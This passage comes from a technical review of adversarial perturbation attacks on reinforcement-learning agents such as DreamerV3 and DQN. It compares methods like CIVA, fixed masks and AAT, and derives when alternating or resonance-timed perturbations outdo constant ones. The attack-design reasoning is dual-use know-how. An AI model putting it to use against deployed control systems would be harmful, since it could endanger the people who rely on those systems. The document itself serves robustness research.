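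| Gradients from predicted reward instead of the critic | 4.8% | 0.54 |

The choice of directions clearly matters. Random directions do badly, as expected, because 32 of them contain on average only 32/12,288, or 0.3%, of the squared length of any given gradient. The version based on predicted reward is a more informative control. DreamerV3 also learns to predict the reward of the next step, and perturbations aimed at this prediction changed the action probabilities almost as much as the full attack did (KL divergence of 1.05 compared with 1.13), but reduced the agent's return only slightly. The critic estimates rewards further ahead, so its gradient seems to point to changes that matter over many steps.

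The weak result of the full-pixel search is harder to interpret. A search over all pixels can use any perturbation that CIVA can build, so an ideal search would lower the critic's estimate at least as far on each frame. It might still reduce the return less, because the largest immediate drop in the critic's estimate need not lead to the largest loss of return. But eight steps from a fresh start may also be too few, while CIVA continues from the previous frame and in effect optimizes over hundreds of frames. The paper does not specify whether the full-pixel search also starts from its previous perturbation, so the stored directions may not fully explain CIVA's advantage.

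Smoothing adds no strength, since the attack did slightly more damage without it. The researchers keep it because it makes the perturbation steadier.

The CIVA paper also says that searching among 32 weights makes the attack about ten times faster per frame than searching among all pixels, but it gives no timings, and the method as described does not support the claim. At each step, CIVA computes the gradient for all 12,288 pixel values, which requires a forward and a backward pass through the victim, and then converts it into 32 numbers. The full-pixel search needs the same passes, so CIVA should take at least as long unless the full-pixel search uses more steps. With all this extra computation, CIVA gained less than three percentage points over a fixed mask on walker walk.

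### How far to trust the comparison

The CIVA table credits the fixed mask to the 2022 paper by Tekgul and colleagues, but the mask is UAP-RL, the CIVA researchers' own method, which targets the action probabilities. The result therefore does not test UAP-S or UAP-O.

The mask's objective also doesn't account for the agent's memory. It measures the effect of adding the pattern to one recorded observation, but during the attack the memory already contains the effects of the same pattern in earlier frames. Most of the other attacks don't account for this either. Only PA-AD learns from the return over a whole episode, and it was not the strongest attack in any of the three environments.

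Comparing these results with those from 2022 reveals little about the effect of memory. The DQN agent of Tekgul and colleagues lost every game of Pong to a fixed mask with a budget of 0.01, while DreamerV3 lost only three points to a mask with a budget of 0.094. But the two agents also differ in their networks, training and input images, and the masks came from different procedures. To isolate the effect of memory, a study would have to apply the same mask method to two agents that differ in little else.

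Some of the ranking could be due to chance, because five episodes is a small sample and the paper does not report the spread between them. On walker walk, CIVA and the mask are 27 points apart, and another five episodes might reverse their order.

Another concern is that some of the Pong and Crafter rows may rest on a single game. All the Pong returns are whole numbers, but the average of five whole-number scores is whole only about one time in five. The chance that all six attacked averages would be whole is about 1 in 15,600, unless the five games nearly always ended with the same score. Every Crafter return ends in .10, which is also what single episodes would produce.

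MAD and DAPGD differ only in how they measure the distance between two sets of action probabilities. MAD lowered the Pong score by 14 points and DAPGD by two, but on walker walk DAPGD did about ten times as much damage as MAD. Reversals this large suggest that each attack's settings, or luck, matter as much as the method. As with UAP-RL, the pseudocode for both starts where the loss has no gradient, so the outcome may depend on how the code leaves that point.

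*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *CIVA*, suggests that per-step attacks can do considerably better. It searches automatically for the best attack settings on each task. The attacks compute a separate perturbation for each frame, with no stored directions or smoothing. On DreamerV3, the attacks it found reduced normalized reward by an average of 1.03 over 26 Atari games and 0.68 over 20 continuous-control tasks, compared with 0.45 and 0.35 for random search over the same settings. A reduction above 1 is presumably possible because the score in games such as Pong can fall below zero.

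The program also chose the perturbation budget, so its results are not directly comparable with a table where every attack has a budget of 24/255. But Guo and colleagues warn that poorly tuned attacks make an agent look more robust than it is, so the mask's lead over the per-step attacks on walker walk in the CIVA comparison may partly reflect weak settings for those attacks.

### When a constant error is weaker than a changing one

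Even with perfect tuning, a fixed mask can lose strength simply because it never changes. A small control problem shows when this happens. An agent has to keep an object at position 0. At each step it sees the position x with an error d, and moves the object by −K times what it sees:

$$x'=x-K(x+d)=(1-K)\,x-K\,d$$

The gain K sets how strongly the agent corrects. With K = 0.5 it corrects half of the deviation it observes, and with K = 1.5 it overshoots and has to correct in the opposite direction. The object stays under control for any K between 0 and 2.

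If d is constant, the object settles where x′ = x, which gives x = −d. It sits at a distance d from the target whatever the gain. If d changes sign at every step, the object swings from side to side, and the size c of the swing satisfies

$$c=\frac{K}{2-K}\,d$$

The last column of the table gives the typical size of the deviation when the sign of each error is random.

| Gain | Constant error | Alternating error | Random signs |
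|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.5 | d | d/3 | 0.6d |
| K = 1 | d | d | d |
| K = 1.5 | d | 3d | 1.7d |

For K = 1.5 and d = 1, the alternating error moves the object from 0 to −1.5, then to 2.25, −2.63 and 2.81, approaching a steady swing between −3 and 3. Each error comes as the agent overshoots and pushes the object further in the same direction. For K = 0.5, the agent doesn't overshoot, and each error partly undoes the one before.

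Writing out how past errors add up shows which sequence is worst for any gain:

$$x_n=-K\sum_{j\ge 0}(1-K)^j\,d_{n-1-j}$$

To make x_n as large as possible, an attacker should give each error the same sign as its weight (1 − K)^j. For K below 1, all the weights are positive, so the best errors all have the same sign, and no attack with the same budget can beat a constant error. For K above 1, the weights alternate in sign, so most of a constant error's effect cancels out.

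A fixed mask may be at a greater disadvantage when the task has a threshold. Suppose the object is a paddle that reaches 2d either side of its centre, and the ball arrives at 0. With K = 1.5, a constant error leaves the paddle off centre by d, so it still hits every ball, but an alternating error moves it up to 3d off centre, and it misses. Something similar could explain why the mask lowered DreamerV3's Pong score by only three points when MAD lowered it by 14, but none of the experiments tests this.

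A fixed mask can also push the agent different ways in different states, so it is not quite the same as a constant error. The example applies best where the mask's effect is similar in every state. CIVA's results on walker walk give some evidence that fast changes add little. Its smoothing would shrink weights that changed sign at every frame to a seventh of their size, yet removing the smoothing raised the damage only from 26.1% to 26.8%. Liang and colleagues found the opposite tendency on their simulated robots, where attacks weakened as the perturbation became nearly constant.

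### Attacks planned as a sequence

The rule for choosing signs carries over to real controllers. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, used it against a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They approximated the network and the cart by a linear system, then computed Φ[n], which describes how strongly, and in which direction, an error affects the pole's angle n steps later. To do the most harm at step T, the attacker sets the error at step t to

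$$w[t]=w_\infty\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\Phi[T-t]\big)$$

where w_∞ is the largest error allowed. In the simple control problem, Φ[n] is −K(1 − K)^{n−1}, which gives the constant or alternating sequence, depending on K.

The errors affected only the measured angle and were at most about 0.07 degrees. Over a million steps of random errors, the pole never leaned more than about 0.07 degrees. The planned sequence of 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds, made it lean 0.44 degrees, which is 29 standard deviations above the average under random errors. Wang and colleagues explain that their sequence excites the resonance of the controlled system, as well-timed pushes raise a swing. A policy can therefore look safe in a long random test and still be vulnerable to errors of the same size. Wang and colleagues did not compare the sequence with a constant error.

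The sequence depends on the time step but not on the pole's state, so an attacker can compute it all beforehand and play it back. An attack prepared in advance therefore doesn't need a constant perturbation. UAP-S already cycles through four patterns, although its search selects them to change single decisions, not to build up an oscillation. For an agent that sees images, an attacker could in principle store a longer loop of masks, but would have to keep it in time with the agent's movements.

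Another way to link perturbations is to train a network to generate each one from those before it. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) does this with a transformer. The transformer takes in recent states, actions and perturbations over windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps and outputs the next perturbation in a single pass. During training, it learns to favour perturbations that did more harm than usual in similar states.

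The attack, called AAT, lowered scores in Breakout much more than FGSM did. A PPO agent that scores 426.6 without an attack scored 40.6 under FGSM and 6.9 under AAT. Against a DQN agent, TSGE, another attack that learns from rewards, was about as strong as AAT (the agent scored 6.4 under TSGE and 6.6 under AAT). In Pong, a DQN agent trained with SA-MDP scored 17.4 under FGSM but −8.2 under AAT. AAT took 1.6 milliseconds per perturbation in Pong, compared with 5.3 for a multi-step version of FGSM.

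It is unclear how much of this comes from linking the perturbations, because AAT also learns from the reward that the victim loses, which FGSM ignores. He and colleagues found that the attack improved as they went from one window to three and hardly improved beyond that, so a longer history seems to help. They did not test a version with no history or compare the attack with a fixed mask. Their budget limits the Euclidean length of a perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, so their scores can't be compared with those of the Atari masks.

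AAT also needs more preparation than a mask. In their test of data quality, He et al. trained it on 20,000 recorded episodes of attacks, and the recordings had to contain effective attacks. In Seaquest, a DQN agent scored 2,385 when undisturbed. AAT reduced the score to 360 after training on episodes in which FGSM removed more than 80% of the score, but only to 2,326 after training on random perturbations.
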